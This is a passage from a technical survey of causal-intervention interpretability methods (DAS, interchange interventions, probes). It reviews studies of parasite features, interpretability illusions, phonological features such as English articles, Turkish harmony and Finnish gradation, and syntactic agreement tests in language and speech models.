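For rotations the same team proves a similar theorem with stricter conditions. The separation δ must exceed max + τ, and the spreads within a feature value along *p* and *q* must add up to less than twice the gap. In other words, the inputs must differ more in the unrelated property than they vary along the steering direction. The original example satisfies this, since 0.9 is more than 0.3 and 0.1 is less than 0.2. (The written proof uses the difference of *p* and *q*, which under the stated definitions moves states to the wrong side of the boundary.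 Their sum gives the intended result.)

Calling the outcome a parasite also requires the two directions to be causally independent, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of causal independence. They say it is enough that the properties are unrelated in the data, as gender and verb number are in English, or that moving the state along one direction doesn't shift the output boundary along the other. The properties in a hypothesis that a researcher would seriously propose are usually related, so the case against it has to come from experiments.

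### Gender and verbs, carrying and sums

The experiments use maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations. After the rotation, a linear map on two coordinates adds three adjustable parameters. The swap replaces one of those two coordinates.

For the gender rule, the team trained such maps on Pythia-1b with 400 pairs of sentences like "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", then tested them on 50 others. The maps strongly affected verb number in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Rotations also shifted the verbs, but less consistently. The training set included same-gender pairs, for which the target was no change in the balance between singular and plural verbs. The experiment therefore shows that swapping gender can shift verb number, but not that the model fits the rule as stated, which would require plural verbs after every feminine subject.

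In two other models, the best layers had these odds scores:

| Model | Rotation | Slightly freer map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.53 means the swap shifted the odds towards the predicted verb by a factor of about 13. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did this as well as the freer map, so researchers who use ordinary DAS cannot assume it avoids spurious features. It is not yet known why the models differ.

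No linguist would propose the gender rule, so by itself it does little harm. The other experiment tests a hypothesis from a published benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is", it might first compute whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 and then use this carry to raise the tens digit. If the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, swapping in its carry value should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly freer maps found one after training on 34,400 pairs, with the best result in layer 20. Someone who had tried a rotation first and then a freer map could reasonably have reported that the model contained a carry variable that the rotation had missed.

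Three further results suggest the opposite. In one, the team removed the two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state, and the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 over ten trials. The subspace the team found may therefore matter very slightly more than a random one. But if all digits are equally common, 45 out of 100 pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so a model that had lost the carry variable should have made far more mistakes.

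They also moved randomly chosen test sums to points across the plane and plotted how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two clean groups along one diagonal. Along the other diagonal, the answer went up or down by 10, and both groups lay in the area between, where answers stayed the same. This implies that setting *both* coordinates to those of a sum with the opposite carry would leave the tens digit unchanged, although setting only one of them changes it. The two-dimensional gender case has the same structure, because replacing the whole state of "the man" with that of "the woman" gives (1, −0.2), which is still singular.

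In a comparison plot of the same kind for ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1b, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

The most damaging result came when the team used the same layer and setup to train maps for rules that make no arithmetical sense, in which the carry changes the answer by any number from 1 to 9. The maps scored at least 96.6% for every rule. A high score for a change of 10 is therefore almost no evidence of how the model adds. The model may still encode a carry variable non-linearly, but the team has not found it with these maps.

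### Unused directions and cancelling ones

In an earlier dispute over a narrower version of the problem, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" that arises from combining a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The disconnected direction distinguishes the inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The dormant direction could change the output, but has the same value for all natural inputs.

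They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For input *x* the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third does the work. Swapping the coordinate halfway between the first two units, with a source input *x*′, gives

((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

and the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′. The swap looks perfect, although it leaves the only unit that does the copying untouched.

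Transformers have plenty of room in their perceptron layers for information that has no effect later in the model. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers has 3,072 internal numbers, which a matrix reduces to 768 before they rejoin the running sum. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore don't affect anything that follows.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find where GPT-2 Small stores the order of the two names in indirect object identification, the task with Juana and Kristi. They took one direction from inside a perceptron layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the other from the hidden state after that layer. The percentages measure how much of the model's preference for the correct name a swap removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

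| Swapped part | Inside the perceptron | Hidden state after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the perceptron, most of the swap's effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot influence anything. This was not true in the hidden state, where the disconnected part is the part that three name-copying attention heads cannot pick up. Overfitting to particular words doesn't explain the difference, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. The illusion was weaker when measured by how often the swap flipped the predicted name, the most common measure in causal abstraction. The perceptron swap flipped it in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the hidden-state swap.

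Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it would reject good explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. A useful feature may well lie partly in dimensions that the next layer ignores, because a network doesn't have to store information only where a particular later component reads it. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

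Simple algebra shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. The output of the copying network can also be written as

(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₁ − *h*₂) + *h*₃

Each bracket equals *x* on natural inputs. On this description, the network has two working copies of *x* that cancel each other, and the swap changes one of them. The network's behaviour is consistent with both "disconnected plus dormant" and "two copies that cancel". Makelov and colleagues concede this, but argue that almost exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common. They also found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random ones, which suggests that the directions do not depend on anything the layer has learned.

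Parasite features can occur without a disconnected direction. A real language model uses gender to choose pronouns, so the direction that encodes gender is connected to the output, and removing only the disconnected part would leave a parasite intact. The steering direction may also be active in ordinary sentences, as verb number is. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusion as a special case. They consider a parasite unfaithful because it combines unrelated directions, whether or not one of them is disconnected.

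Swapping the whole state gives a baseline that requires no learning. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the gender example, the 45-degree part moves the verb coordinate by +1 and the remaining part moves it by −1, for a total of 0.

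They found that such excesses were common. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, a direction trained with the usual DAS loss (cross-entropy) moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. This loss keeps rewarding larger effects. Across fourteen models, replacing it with a loss whose target is the effect of copying the whole state removed most of the excess in the last state before the output. Comparing a direction's effect with that of copying the whole state works when the expected output is the source's own output. The comparison is less useful for predictions such as *evlar*, or 81 in the carry example, which copying the source's whole state would not be expected to produce.

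Swaps may also create states that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured this for DAS, sparse autoencoders and a method that moves states along the average difference between two groups. All three had high success rates, but the states they produced differed from natural ones by more than two natural samples differed from each other. This divergence may be harmless, for example if it involves only disconnected directions. It is a problem when the intervention succeeds because the unusual state activates a normally inactive pathway.

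### An order for the checks

The removal test and the plot below need only the map the experimenter has already fitted. The control rule requires another round of training, and the last two checks need more sentences.

1. Remove the subspace, run the network on ordinary inputs, and compare the result with the removal of random subspaces of the same size. If accuracy drops much further than in the random case, the network depends on something in the subspace. That something may be only the steering direction. In the two-dimensional example, removing the plane would ruin number agreement although the gender rule is false. As in amnesic probing, an unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the loss. The test has no meaning for a task that the network doesn't perform, which is why the team could not apply it to the gender rule.

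2. Plot the outputs across the subspace and mark where the natural inputs lie. If each group lies in the region that produces its own output, the result is not the simple kind of parasite found for the carry. The position of the groups is better evidence than the angle between the two directions, because a linear map can change angles but cannot move a group from one output region to another. The plot can be misleading if the properties go together in the data. If every feminine subject in the sample were plural, both groups would lie in the right regions and the map might still be using gender. Beyond two dimensions, the plot also becomes hard to make.

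3. Fit a deliberately absurd rule with the same map family, location and amount of training. For the Turkish plural, the control could make stems that begin with a vowel take *-lar* and all others *-ler*. If it scores about as well as the real rule, the real score is not evidence, though the real rule might still be true. A low score shows that the map cannot join just any two directions at that location, but it might still have joined the two in question. The control needs the same form as the real rule, with one fixed output for each feature value, or it may fail merely because it is harder to fit. Like the random-network baseline, it shows how much the fitting can achieve without the hypothesis being true, but it does so in the trained network, where the steering directions are.

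4. Test the map on new words and new constructions. This exposes memorisation but not parasites, because gender is as easy to detect in new nouns as in old ones. Sutter and colleagues demonstrate this with sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", from which Llama-3.1-8B has to judge the sentiment. They trained a map to make the *subject* decide, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that did not occur in training, the swap still made the predicted label about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. New constructions are a harder test, since both directions have to keep their roles when the word order changes. A parasite made from two general properties could pass that as well.

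5. Measure how far the altered states are from natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another, and take the distance between two natural samples as the baseline. A result near the baseline makes it unlikely that the swap works by pushing the network into unfamiliar territory. A larger one is not enough to reject a feature, because even a faithful swap creates combinations that never occur, such as *ev* with a back vowel value. A parasite can also pass. The altered state (0, 0.8) is far from both "the man" and "the woman", but it may be exactly where the network puts "the keys", which is plural and has no gender. The experimenter would notice the distance in a sample of singular people and miss it in a sample of all subjects.

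## Tests on sound patterns and word forms

The English indefinite article raises much the same question as the Turkish plural, except that its form depends on the word that follows. Speakers say *a banana* and *an apple*, and they choose by sound rather than spelling, so *hour* takes *an* and *university* takes *a*. As a causal rule, *f* is 1 if the next word begins with a vowel sound, and *g* gives *an* for 1 and *a* for 0. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this feature in three small language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B.

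### A direction for words that take *an*

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token. Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on these embeddings to separate words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound. The first letter of an English word usually matches its first sound, so a classifier could score well by tracking only the letter. To rule this out, they trained it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as *apple* and *banana*, and tested it on words where the two conflict, such as *hour* and *university*.

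| Model | Training tokens | Exceptions classified correctly | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,934 | 41 of 41 | none |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8,915 | 39 of 41 | *heir*, *honors* |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9,873 | 49 of 50 | *hei* |

A first-letter rule would get all these exceptions wrong. The distinction also seems to occupy a single dimension. After Kim and Lee removed the classifier's direction from all the embeddings, a new linear classifier did no better than guessing, and a small non-linear network stayed near chance on the exceptions.

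It is less clear that the direction represents sound. The labels came from article use in Wikipedia rather than from a pronouncing dictionary. A token counted as vowel-initial if at least 95% of its occurrences after an article followed *an*, so the classifier learned to separate words that take *an* from words that take *a*. The exceptions show that the direction doesn't just encode the first letter, but it could still encode which article usually precedes each word.

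These models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so a record in those vectors of which words follow *an* would help with prediction. After *an*, the model has to raise the probability of thousands of words at once, which would be easy if their vectors all shared a component. That component would let a classifier label *hour* correctly, even if it contained no information about the word's pronunciation. A sharper test would take labels from a dictionary and apply the classifier to words that rarely follow an article.

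The problem is similar to that of defining the Turkish feature as "takes *-ler*", which only renames the output. Here, though, the feature belongs to one word and the output is a different word. Testing whether the model uses the feature when choosing the article still requires an intervention.

### Invented words without letters

In 1958 Jean Berko tested whether English speakers could inflect words they had never heard, such as *wug*. Kim and Lee built a version of her test from vectors instead of letters. They drew 500 random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of real words, removed each vector's component along the classifier's direction *d*, and added back a chosen amount α:

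*z*(α) = *z* − (*z*·*d*) *d* + α*d*

Here *d* has length 1, so the formula sets one coordinate and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. This is the same as a one-dimensional interchange intervention, except that the experimenter chooses the new value instead of taking it from a source word.

Kim and Lee used each vector as the embedding of an unused token, then asked the model to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with that token as the noun. Chinese doesn't distinguish between *a* and *an*, so the source sentence didn't indicate which to use. They varied α over 30 values and recorded the most probable word after "I saw". Almost all 500 vectors led to *a* when α was near the average for consonant-initial words, and most led to *an* when it was near the average for vowel-initial words. The preference for *a* was stronger, which Kim and Lee attributed to *a* being more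 common in English.

Memory for individual words cannot explain this result, because the tokens were new to the model. They also differed substantially from real words, since their cosine similarity to the closest real embedding averaged between 0.17 and 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for real words. The model could still be relying on analogy, as it could with the invented stem *mekat*, because moving a vector along *d* also brings it closer to thousands of real words that take *an*.

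Unlike a direction from DAS, this direction came from a classifier trained without interventions, so the fitting didn't reward it for changing the article. That makes a parasite feature less likely, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to *d*. A control with meaningless divisions of the vocabulary would help test this, but Kim and Lee don't describe one.

They call the behaviour a rule-like generalisation, and add in a footnote that the term describes how the model behaves. They do not claim that the model encodes or applies a symbolic rule, and say their experiments were not designed to determine whether it does.

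### Choosing the article before its word exists

In the translation task, the prompt already contained the noun. When a model writes freely, it has to choose *a* or *an* before producing the next word, so Kim and Lee suspected that it predicts that word in advance. They tested this with FutureLens, an existing method that predicts a later hidden state from an earlier one.

In the sentence "I saw an apple", the hidden state at *saw* determines *an*, and the final hidden state at *an* determines *apple*. For each layer, Kim and Lee fitted an orthogonal matrix *W* and a constant shift that turn the first state into an estimate of the second. They then checked which words the estimate made probable. In the late layers, the correct next word was among the top five in about 90% of cases, well above the figure for randomly chosen tokens. They kept only examples in which the model correctly predicted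 both the article and the word after it, so the figure applies to predictable text.

Because *W* is orthogonal, its transpose can carry *d* back to the position before the article:

*s* = *W*ᵀ*d* / |*W*ᵀ*d*|

Kim and Lee took 1,000 examples in which the model gave *a* a higher probability than *an*, and 1,000 in which it gave *an* the higher probability. In each example, they replaced the hidden state's component along *s* with its average value for the other article. In the best layer of each model, this reversed the order in about 84–90% of examples. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model that uses separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens. At layer 78 of 80, the replacement changed *an* to *a* in 92.5% of cases and *a* to *an* in 79.7%.

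These large effects from one direction have another possible explanation. Steering works only in the final layers, where the hidden state may already contain the choice of article. The experimenters fitted *W* only on examples in which the next token was *a* or *an*. If the state already encodes "the next token is *an*", *W* can predict from this that the following word takes *an*. Carried back through *W*, *d* would then represent the choice of article rather than a forecast that leads to it. Steering along this direction would flip the article in either case.

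The steering effect emerges in later layers than the forecast does. This would be expected if *s* represented the decision, although a model could also make a forecast early and use it late. Comparing *s* with the direction that directly raises the score of *an* and lowers that of *a* would help distinguish these explanations. Kim and Lee describe the mechanism as an inference from an auxiliary probe and say they have not identified the exact computations. The translation test does not have this weakness, because the experimenter changed the noun's vector and the article changed as a result.

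### Four more languages, and a question about sounds

Kim and Lee repeated the test with invented tokens in four other languages, each with a model suited to the language.

| Language | Forms | What the choice depends on | Average flips when steering before the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | object particle *-eul* / *-reul* | whether the noun ends in a consonant | does not apply |
| Turkish | "in, at" *-de, -te* / *-da, -ta* | backness of the preceding vowel | does not apply |
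| Italian | "a" *un* / *uno* | how the next word begins | 66.3% |
| French | "the" *le, la* / *l'* | whether the next word begins with a vowel | 74.9% |

In all four, moving the invented token along the learned direction shifted the model's top choice towards the corresponding form. The last column applies only where the form comes before the noun. In Korean and Turkish the noun comes first, so there is nothing to predict.

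The Turkish test concerns vowel harmony, so it is the closest of these tests to the plural design described earlier. Kim and Lee again took their labels from usage, counting a token as front if at least 95% of the relevant suffixes after it were front. *Saat* takes front suffixes, so this procedure would class it as front whichever vowel a phonologist gives it. This is convenient, but it makes the feature depend on the output by definition. Kim and Lee describe a test on exceptions for English but not for Turkish. A Turkish test with words like *saat* and *petrol* would show whether the direction follows the suffix or the visible vowel.

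They also counted *-de* and *-te* as one outcome, and *-da* and *-ta* as the other. The suffix's consonant depends on the last sound of the stem, as in *okulda* (at school) and *parkta* (at the park). Counting the four forms separately would show whether a change in backness also changes the consonant, much as the genitive shows whether a swap has changed rounding.

In the last experiment, Kim and Lee used the English tokens again but asked the model directly whether a noun begins with a vowel sound or, in a second version, a consonant sound. Changing α had a much weaker and less consistent effect on the answers than it had on the article. They conclude that the feature the model uses to choose an article is not reliably available when it answers questions about pronunciation. They point out that a model can learn the two skills from different evidence, one from articles in running text and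 the other from written descriptions of how words sound.

This fits the idea that *d* records which article a word takes. But the failure on invented words is hard to interpret without the models' scores on real ones, because models of this size may answer such questions badly even for *apple* and *hour*.

### Switching off Finnish gradation

Researchers were intervening on sound patterns before large language models became the usual subject. *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?* (Silfverberg, Tyers and colleagues, 2021) studies consonant gradation in Finnish, in which *p*, *t* and *k* change in certain forms of a word. In the genitive, *kiukku* (anger) becomes *kiukun*, *johto* (lead) becomes *johdon* and *kyky* (skill) becomes *kyvyn*. Some words do the reverse, such as *liike* (motion), whose genitive is *liikkeen*. The researchers counted 17 alternations in their data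 and asked whether a network learns them separately or as a single process.

Ten LSTMs learned to turn the basic form of a noun into its genitive. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a word letter by letter and updates a running state. The ten differed only in their random starting weights. Each was trained on 4,317 nouns and inflected about 95% of the test nouns correctly.

The supposed feature was "gradation happens here". The experimenters looked at the hidden state's 500 numbers individually, without rotating the state. For each number, they compared its average value at consonants that undergo gradation with its average at similar consonants that do not, and kept the five with the largest differences. They then tested these five on words not used in the selection. Eight of the ten networks had at least one number that differed significantly for *p*, *t* and *k* alike. In most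 cases the same number responded both when a double consonant became single and when a consonant turned into another sound. Whether such shared numbers support one theory over another depends on what each theory predicts.

To test whether the numbers affect the output, Silfverberg and colleagues multiplied them by factors from 1 down to −25 at the consonant in question. If the numbers control gradation, *luukku* should then become *luukkun* instead of the correct *luukun*. The results varied widely between networks:

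| Network | Numbers shared by *p*, *t* and *k* | Effect of scaling the top numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | over half of the outputs lacked gradation |
| 7 | one | about 7% lacked gradation |
| 8 | none | almost no effect |

Scaling five random numbers had little effect on gradation in any network, so the effect in network 9 did not come from general damage. But if a shared number controlled gradation, a different network should have shown the strongest effect. Network 9 may instead have separate numbers for the different consonants, and scaling several of them at once may switch off each in turn. The scaling experiment therefore shows that some networks store the information in a few places, but not that they have a single variable for gradation.

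The intervention was also crude by later standards. Scaling by −25 pushes the state to values that no word would produce, and as the factor became more extreme, the networks wrote more forms with errors other than just missing gradation. The researchers scaled however many numbers gave the largest effect, so the reported effects are somewhat inflated. They also intervened only on words that normally undergo gradation, so the experiment shows that one can remove the change from *luukku*, but not that one can add it to a word such as *auto* (car), whose genitive *auton* keeps its *t*.

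Interchange interventions between words with and without gradation, run in both directions, would avoid several of these problems. In one network, such a test could also check the direction of the change, because one activation value was positive for words like *laukku* (bag), which lose a *k*, and negative for words like *lauseke* (phrase), which gain one. That value was also strongly active for the loanword *basilika* (basil), which the network correctly inflected without gradation, so strong activation alone did not determine whether the network applied gradation.

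One error suggests that at least some of the learning was general. A network produced *bammun* instead of *bambun* as the genitive of *bambu* (bamboo), extending to *b* the change that turns *rumpu* (drum) into *rummun*. The training data contained no example of that change with *b*. The researchers checked whether similarity between the network's vectors for *p* and *b* explained the error, but found no clear explanation.

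### Intended and pronounced sounds

Speech models allow tests that text models cannot, because their input contains sounds that spelling hides. When people say *clean pan*, they often close their lips early for the *p*, so the *n* comes out as [m], but listeners still hear *clean*. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) investigates how Wav2Vec2, a model that turns speech into letters, recovers the intended consonant.

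The first test compared recordings like "clea[m] pan", where the following [p] can turn the [n] of "clean" into [m], with recordings like "clea[m] spoon", where the following [s] cannot. The model wrote the intended consonant more often in recordings like "clea[m] pan", so it was sensitive to the following sound. It still wrote the intended consonant in about 40% of recordings like "clea[m] spoon", probably helped by what it had learned about English words, since *cleam* is not an English word. When the altered form was a real word, as in "a quick ru[m] picks you up", the model mostly wrote what the speaker had pronounced.

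Pouw and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish, for example, *n* from *m* in each layer. When the model wrote *clean*, the probes identified the sound as [m] in the earlier layers and as *n* in the last ones. When it wrote *cleam*, they identified the sound as [m] in every layer. The researchers describe the change from [m] to *n* as a shift from the surface form to the underlying form, as a rule-based phonologist would.

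A simpler possibility is that some of the shift reflects spelling. A model that is about to write the letter *n* must represent that letter somewhere near its output, whatever it does with sounds. Pouw and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of Wav2Vec2 that had never learned to transcribe. They found similar patterns except in the final layers, which are the ones that matter here, where the results for the different conditions converged instead of separating.

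Their causal experiment is an interchange intervention. The source was "thi[m] packet", which the model transcribed as *thin packet*, and the base was "thi[m] leaflet", which it transcribed as *thim leaflet*. They replaced the output of one component at a time in the base run with its output from the source run, and checked whether *thim* turned into *thin*.

In layers 1 to 5, replacing a perceptron's output during the [l] of *leaflet* with its output during the [p] of *packet* was enough, and replacing it for the whole word had no stronger effect. In later layers, replacements worked only inside *thi[m]*. Information about the next consonant had apparently reached the [m] by then, and two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5, seemed to carry it there.

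This traces a cue through the network but doesn't show exactly what the cue is. The swap may have moved everything about [p], although a phonologist would say that only its place of articulation, the lips, matters. Sources beginning with [b] and [k] could test this. Both sounds are stops, but only [b] uses the lips, so if the phonologist is right, only [b] should make the model write *thin*.

The detailed results also come from a single pair. In other examples, according to Pouw and colleagues, the perceptrons behaved consistently but the attention heads varied. The model's output for the pair also depended on the surrounding sentence. In one of the other two sentences they used, the model produced *thim packet*, and in another it produced *thin* before *leaflet*, the opposite of what the test requires. Several pairs with the same predicted outcome would give a firmer result than one pair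 that happened to produce the required output.

Researchers have also intervened on networks that produce speech. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which turns random numbers into data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell this output from real data. In *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš (2020) trained one on recordings of English syllables. English speakers pronounce the *p* in *pit* with a puff of air, but not the *p* in *spit*, and the generator learned to shorten the puff after an [s]. Beguš made the [s] appear, disappear or grow louder by changing some of the generator's input numbers.

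A second network learned a small artificial language with vowel harmony, in which a prefix has one vowel before front-vowel stems and another before all other stems. In Beguš (2020), *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations*, one of the generator's 100 random numbers controlled whether the word had a prefix. With this number set to −4.5, all 100 generated words had a prefix, and at 4.5 only one in 100 did. The number was always between −1 and 1 during training, so this test also used values far outside the training range.

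The vowel of the prefix matched the stem in 162 of 210 prefixed words (77.1%), although the training data contained no mismatches. Beguš argues that harmony arises when the number for the prefix interacts with others. The control over the prefix is impressive for a network trained on only 270 recordings, but it affects whether a prefix is present, not which vowel it has. The random numbers are also the generator's input, so changing one is closer to giving the network a different word to produce than to altering an intermediate feature.

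### Phonemes that DAS could not find

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which DAS largely failed but another kind of intervention succeeded. The model was an LSTM that receives a word as a series of phonemes (distinct speech sounds), compresses it into a single state, and repeats the word from that state. It had learned the 30,000 most frequent English words. Some words, such as *gum* and *mug*, contain the same phonemes, so the state must record the position of each phoneme to distinguish them.

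The feature was the phoneme at a given position, and each pair consisted of a real word and a copy with one phoneme changed. For example, the experimenters might replace the vowel in *plant* with the one in *lip*. They first checked that the network could repeat both forms. After the intervention, the network had to produce the whole altered word correctly.

One method was a variant of DAS that assigned coordinates to positions in the word and copied those for one position from a source word with the desired phoneme there. The other methods added a vector to the state:

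*z*′ = *z* + φ(*p*) ⊙ (*x*_new − *x*_old)

Here *x*_old and *x*_new are vectors for the two phonemes, φ(*p*) is a set of multipliers for position *p*, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element. In the "onion" version, the multipliers decay exponentially with a linear drift. In the "spiral" version, they shrink towards a baseline and the direction also turns with position.

| Altered word | DAS, single phonemes | DAS, pairs of neighbouring phonemes | Onion | Spiral |
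|---|---|---|---|---|
| invented | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| real | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.901 | 0.927 |

A researcher who used only the first method would have reported that the network has no separate representation of the phoneme at each position. As an analogy, suppose a network stores the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 3.7, and the researcher wants to replace the 7 with the 2 from 5.2. Copying the whole number changes both digits and gives 5.2, but adding 0.1 × (2 − 7) = −0.5 gives 3.2, which is correct. No rotation can put the two digits on separate axes, because they share a direction and differ in scale.

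The comparison is not entirely even, because DAS has to extract the phoneme from another hidden state, while the additive methods are given the identity of both phonemes and learn how to encode the difference. Their success shows that the second half of the network can use such a code, but not that the first half produces it. Momeni and colleagues offer separate evidence that it does. In the trained network, each new phoneme changed the state less than the one before, whereas in three untrained networks the size of the change stayed flat. DAS also did much better when both members of the pair were real words, scoring 0.57 for single phonemes and 0.70 for pairs. All these results come from one network with 128 units per layer, and a larger one might keep positions further apart.

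None of these studies uses DAS to look for a feature of inflection or vowel harmony. Kim and Lee's Turkish experiment deals with harmony but takes its direction from a classifier, and the DAS experiment by Momeni and colleagues concerns the order of phonemes. Momeni and colleagues also found that their network was worse at producing sequences that its language does not allow. The spiral edit succeeded in 72% of cases overall, but in 87% once they excluded altered words containing a three-phoneme sequence that never occurs in the training words. A DAS test of the Turkish plural would have to account for this effect.

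The Turkish test requires the network to write *evlar*, which breaks vowel harmony, so the network might fail even after a swap in the right place. *A* and *an* don't raise this problem because both are ordinary outputs wherever they occur. Using *saat* as the base and *at* as the source offers a partial check, because the predicted *saatlar* is wrong but looks like a regular Turkish plural. If that swap worked and the one for *evlar* failed, the network might have trouble producing the unusual form, although *saat* could also behave differently because it is an exception.

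## Tests on sentence structure

The effect of a swap between two sentences can appear in a single common token. A full stop can follow "I know who the man liked" because *who* already supplies the object. After "I know that the man liked", the verb still needs an object, such as *him*. A successful swap may produce "I know that the man liked.", which is as wrong as *evlar*, but the network only has to predict a full stop, which it does often. This may be one reason why DAS is more common in work on syntax than on sound patterns.

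In an early experiment on agreement, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024, *Mission: Impossible Language Models*) trained small GPT-2 models on versions of English in which a separate marker shows whether the verb is singular or plural. In one version the marker directly follows the verb. In others it comes four words or tokens later, a counting rule that linguists believe no human language has. Interchange interventions between singular and plural subjects changed the marker the model predicted in all versions, though the model that learned the version with the marker directly after the verb reached high success rates earlier in training. The test requires knowing only where the marker belongs, although calling the counting rule impossible requires a theory of human language. The interventions did not use DAS or any other learned map, so parasite features are not a concern.

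### CausalGym and its arbitrary outputs

Arora and colleagues built 28 of CausalGym's 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, an existing collection of test sentences. SyntaxGym compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, but CausalGym's interventions need two grammatical inputs that lead to different outputs. For agreement, they kept "The author near the senators is" and "The authors near the senators are" and dropped the two ungrammatical combinations. They turned the sentences into templates so words from different items could fill the same slots. Each original test suite has fewer than 50 items, but the templates produce enough pairs for separate training and test sets.

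On each task they compared seven ways of choosing one direction to swap, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first four were DAS, a linear probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts that difference for how the activations vary together. Principal component analysis and *k*-means used no labels. Principal component analysis takes the direction of greatest variation, and *k*-means takes the direction between the centres of two clusters. The seventh method used a random direction.

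They also gave every method a control task. The sentences and their division into two classes stayed the same, but arbitrary words replaced the correct outputs. Where the real task required *he* or *she*, for example, the control required *dog* or *give*. Selectivity is the odds score on the real task minus the odds score on the control. For the model with a billion parameters, the averages were:

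| Method | Odds score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| *k*-means | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Selectivity can exceed the odds score because the control score can be negative. DAS had the largest effect at every model size, but the probe was more selective in models with 160 million parameters or more. Much of DAS's advantage seems to come from training on the model's outputs, which also lets it steer the model towards *dog*.

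This result anticipated the work on parasite features, because *dog* is unrelated to the property that separates the sentences. The comparison of methods includes this control and still holds after the later finding, but good selectivity does not rule out a parasite feature. A model that already has a direction for *is* and *are* may be easier to steer between those two words than between *dog* and *give*, whichever property the map measures.

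None of this requires a grammatical theory, beyond agreement about which continuation each sentence takes.

### When the mechanisms appear in training

Arora and colleagues used the same method to track two harder patterns through the training of Pythia-1b. One involves negative polarity items, words such as *any* and *ever* that normally need a negation, a question or a similar context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with *any*, but if the sentence starts with *The athlete*, the model should prefer *some*. The other pattern is the filler–gap dependency, in which a phrase (the filler) appears away from the place where it belongs in the sentence (the gap). "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" can end there, but if *that* replaces *who*, the sentence still needs a word such as *him*.

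For both patterns, at first the model moved the information almost directly to the position before the output. For *any*, the auxiliary *has* became important at training step 2,000, and *that* at step 3,000. For the filler–gap sentences, the feature had an effect at *who*, the following *the* and the final *of* by step 2,000, but at the main verb only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that models learn these mechanisms in discrete stages.

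That conclusion depends on few checkpoints. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared six checkpoints and found that effects rose steadily and common constructions reached their final pattern before rare ones. When measurements are thousands of steps apart, a sudden change can look the same as a fast but smooth one. DAS also found some effect in the untrained model, so the earliest effects are weak evidence of learning. The order in which positions became important is more credible, because the probe and DAS largely agreed on which positions mattered.

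### Seven constructions with a gap

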